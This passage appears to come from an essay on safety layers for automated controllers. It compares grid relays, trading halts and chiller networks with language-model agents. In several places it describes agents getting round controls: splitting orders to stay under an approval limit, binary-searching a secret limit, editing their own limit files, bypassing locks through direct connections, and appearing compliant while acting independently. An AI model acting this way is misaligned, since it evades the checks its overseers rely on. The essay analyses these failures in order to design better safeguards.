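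Reversible actions offer another kind of delay, because the harm isn't final while it can still be undone. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools that save what they are about to destroy. For example, before deleting a database, a tool copies its structure and contents so that a ready-made script can restore them. Emails and payments to outsiders can't be reversed, so the software marks them as unrecoverable and holds them until every agent ahead in the order has finished.

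Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, and the person or agent who restores it must already have the authority to do so alone. Also, no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it, so a backup can't undo a leak.

Restoration also gets harder with time. In their experiments, restoring a saved file erased work that somebody else had added since. Merging the two versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, but someone still had to sort out overlapping edits. A trip for a reversible action therefore has a deadline, much like a trip for a hot winding, but the deadline depends on other people's work and nobody can read it from a curve.

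### Controllers that respond to their limits

A relay's setting has no effect on a generator until the relay acts, but a trip in a stock market can affect trading before it acts. Many exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, and because this threshold is public, traders can take it into account.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with and without such a halt. In the model, prices swing more sharply as they near the threshold, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the researchers' market data support the model's predictions. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, found that large investors pushed share prices up to the daily maximum and then profited by selling the next day, which is closer to deliberate use of a limit.

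The difficulty in setting a trip is that the threshold itself affects how fast the measured quantity can approach it. If a market can fall by 1 per cent a minute on an ordinary bad day but by 3 per cent a minute just before a halt (illustrative figures), a margin based on ordinary days is a third of the size it should be. Records from before the halt was introduced will not show the faster fall. Choosing a different quantity to trigger the halt can reduce the problem. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in theory that a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by price.

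A cooling network whose weights stay fixed in service responds to its limits much less than a trader does. Training may have adapted it to its limiter, but it doesn't replan each time the limiter acts. A controller that searches for the permitted command that uses the least energy, like the one in the chiller plants, responds a little more, because it tends to choose commands just inside any limit that increases energy use. An adequate margin for error deals with this because the controller doesn't search for ways around the limit.

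A language-model agent can find a way around a limit within a single task, without retraining, because the host adds each refusal to the text that the model reads next. Suppose the host holds orders above €200 for approval, and the agent needs €600 of paper. If the refusal mentions the €200 limit, an obvious next step is to place four orders of €150, which requires no intention to deceive anyone. Giving reasons for refusals helped the customer-service agents stop repeating blocked calls, but reasons can also help an agent stay under a limit without respecting its purpose.

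Keeping the limit secret gives little protection. An agent can locate a limit anywhere between €0 and €1,000 to within a euro in ten attempts, by trying an order, seeing whether it goes through and halving the remaining range each time. It is better to limit the total the company can lose. An agent can't get around a cap on total spending by splitting an order, because the parts add up to the same sum.

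OpenAI's pause of its own agent is some practical evidence for this concern, but we have no good estimate of how often agents plan around limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a hazard analysis, includes a system that appears compliant while acting independently of its controls, and one that understands the controls better than its operators do. These are possible causes to guard against, but their frequencies have not been measured.

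The best reply is that a limit on a physical quantity holds whatever the controller's objective. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent that operates scientific instruments as a fallible operator and never as the safety controller. Limits on movement, speed and exposure belong in the equipment's firmware or control system where possible, and a request outside them should fail before it reaches the hardware. For illustration, if the firmware limits a motor to 2 millimetres a second and a fragile detector is 10 millimetres away, the motor takes at least five seconds to reach it, whatever the agent plans.

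The reply works fully for fans and motors, but only for the quantities that the firmware limits. An agent that obeys every limit on movement can still ruin an experiment by measuring the wrong sample. The nearest equivalent in software is to withhold authority from the agent. If a bank refuses to pay out more than €300 a minute, the agent will find that limit as hard to exceed as a motor's top speed.

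### Layers that the controller can reach

A generator can't rewire its relay, but an agent that is free to edit files may be able to change the file that holds its own limits, perhaps while tidying up old settings. The same action would then create the need for protection and disable the layer meant to provide it, which is worse than a shared sensor that sticks at random.

Separate hardware and credentials solve much of this. The thermostat can drive the fans through its own wiring, and the bank can block a card using authority the agent never had. To check the separation, an engineer can list everything the agent's credentials allow it to change, directly or by running a program. The list should not include any layer's settings, logs or clock, or the means to reset a trip.

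The layer also has to cover every route to the plant. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* proposes a common lock so that agents, people and scripts can't change an instrument's state at the same time. But a program that connects directly to the control system bypasses the lock unless the control system or the firmware also enforces it. An agent that can write and run programs could open such a connection, even if all its official tools use the lock.

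Separate credentials do nothing about shared judgement, so a monitor that is a copy of the agent's model remains a weak check.

### Failure records that end at each retraining

Grid operators know a lot about how relays fail because they count the failures. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees grid reliability in western North America, publishes the share of protection operations that went wrong. The rate was 4.55 per cent in 2024, the lowest in five years, according to its *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). In the last quarter of 2025 it was 4.3 per cent, or 53 misoperations out of 1,223 operations, according to the *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*.

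These rates include needless trips, so they overstate how often a relay fails to act. They also combine many kinds of relay in many places. But an engineer can start from a measured figure and use the next quarter's data to check whether it still holds.

A learned controller rarely builds up such a record. Suppose 300 server halls run the same network with the same layers, and each hall needs its trip once a year. Together they produce about 300 demands a year, just enough to test, as before, whether the trip fails on less than 1 per cent of them. If the owners retrain the network every week, each version produces only about six demands. If the trip works all six times, the owners can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails on less than 39 per cent of demands from that version.

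In their survey of models that predict the results of actions, Wang and colleagues warn that a successful update is not evidence that the system is still safe. A changed predictive model can invalidate the margins of a filter that uses it, and new sensors or software can invalidate the filter's timing. They recommend testing each update on a fixed set of scenarios, releasing it gradually and keeping the old version ready. This gives a new version some record before it has full control, but the scenarios can include only problems that someone anticipated.

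The answer for the server hall is to collect statistics on the trip and stop relying on statistics for the network. The thermostat and the switch don't change when the network does, and their thresholds already allow for the worst command the network could send. That leaves the number of demands, and a latching trip can limit this whatever the network does. If the owners allow at most four resets a year, the network can call on the trip at most five times. If the trip fails on 1 per cent of demands, the result is at most

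5 × 0.01 = 0.05 harmful events a year,

or one in 20 years, even if the limiter never works. This is five times the rate in the earlier calculation with independent layers, but it requires no knowledge of how the network behaves. It does require that nobody bends the rule on resets, and that the network can't affect the trip.

The same answer works for a blocked bank card, but not for a language model that monitors an agent. How often such a monitor misses something depends on what the agent does, so after the company updates the agent, the monitor's old record describes its performance against different behaviour. Updating the monitor causes a similar problem, because the record then describes an earlier version of it.

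### Wrong settings in engineered protection

Engineered protection doesn't meet all the premises either. WECC attributes 57 per cent of the misoperations in 2024 to human error. Incorrect settings caused 88 of the 214 misoperations, 60 per cent more than the year before, and relay failures caused 30. WECC suggests that unfamiliar digital relays and the loss of experienced staff may have contributed to the rise.

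Wrong settings can also make protection act too late. In the third quarter of 2025, incorrect settings caused three relays to trip slowly during faults. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q3 2025* notes that equipment further away has to clear the fault in such cases. According to WECC's *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025), the most serious event of 2024 in WECC's region also began with a wrong setting, left after maintenance, which forced a wind farm out of service, though no customers lost power.

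Even a relay's record depends partly on the people who look after it. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*, which covers another part of the grid, gives a misoperation rate of 7.22 per cent for the same year, with relay failures outnumbering wrong settings. Operators also adapt, for instance by raising a threshold that causes too many trips.

So the comparison shouldn't require the layers around a learned controller to be perfect. Grids tolerate many wrong relay settings because other relays back up the faulty one and because people investigate each misoperation and correct its cause. The owners of a server hall can also install backup layers, investigate misoperations and correct their causes, so the reply succeeds to that extent.

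The comparison is weaker for an agent that looks for another way after each refusal. Suppose one rule in 1,000 is wrong. A generator is exposed to the error only when a disturbance triggers that rule. An agent that tries 100 different approaches to a blocked task, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of finding the error, will find it in almost 10% of such tasks. An agent that reasons about which rules might have gaps would need fewer attempts. The host can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, for example by pausing the agent after a few refusals.

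### Which agents the replies cover

For the cooling network, the replies are good enough that almost all of the engineering argument still holds. Its owners can measure the temperature, calculate the fastest it could rise, and make the thermostat as independent of the network as they like. The argument can apply nearly as well to an instrument-control agent, even one that is a language model, provided that its commands reach the hardware only through firmware that limits them. Whether the argument holds depends more on the plant and how commands reach it than on the kind of controller.

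A purchasing agent is an intermediate case. It responds to limits, but the main harm it can do is to lose money, and the company can hold its orders in a queue and the bank can refuse payments without the agent's cooperation. These safeguards don't cover a rude email to a supplier or a leaked price list. For those, the company has to check each message before it goes out or accept the risk.

Owners can partly predict how much staging and undoing will help. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the agent starts. The ratio is a helpful first check, but one irreversible email among a hundred reversible edits can still cause all the harm.

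Requiring approval before every action that is hard to undo would close that gap, but it has drawbacks. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a policy to recorded agent runs. Once the agent had read something, the policy also treated any step that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible. They could trace 29 attacks to a particular action, and the policy would have required approval for that action in all 29. If it had treated visits to web pages as ordinary reading, it would have done so in only 18.

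The policy triggered about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run. An agent that does 200 tasks a day would then need about 315 approvals, which would take a person more than ten hours at two minutes each. Someone who approves that many requests a day will probably stop reading them. A company can use the policy for an agent that does a few valuable tasks, or it can approve common recipients in advance.

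None of the replies helps much with an agent that has a general-purpose computer, open access to the internet and many passwords. It can do irreversible harm in one step, no single quantity measures that harm, and it can write a program to get around a missing tool. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering at runtime usually can't make an agent with such broad access safe. Its owners would make it safer by taking away the tools and passwords the task doesn't need, until it resembles the purchasing agent.
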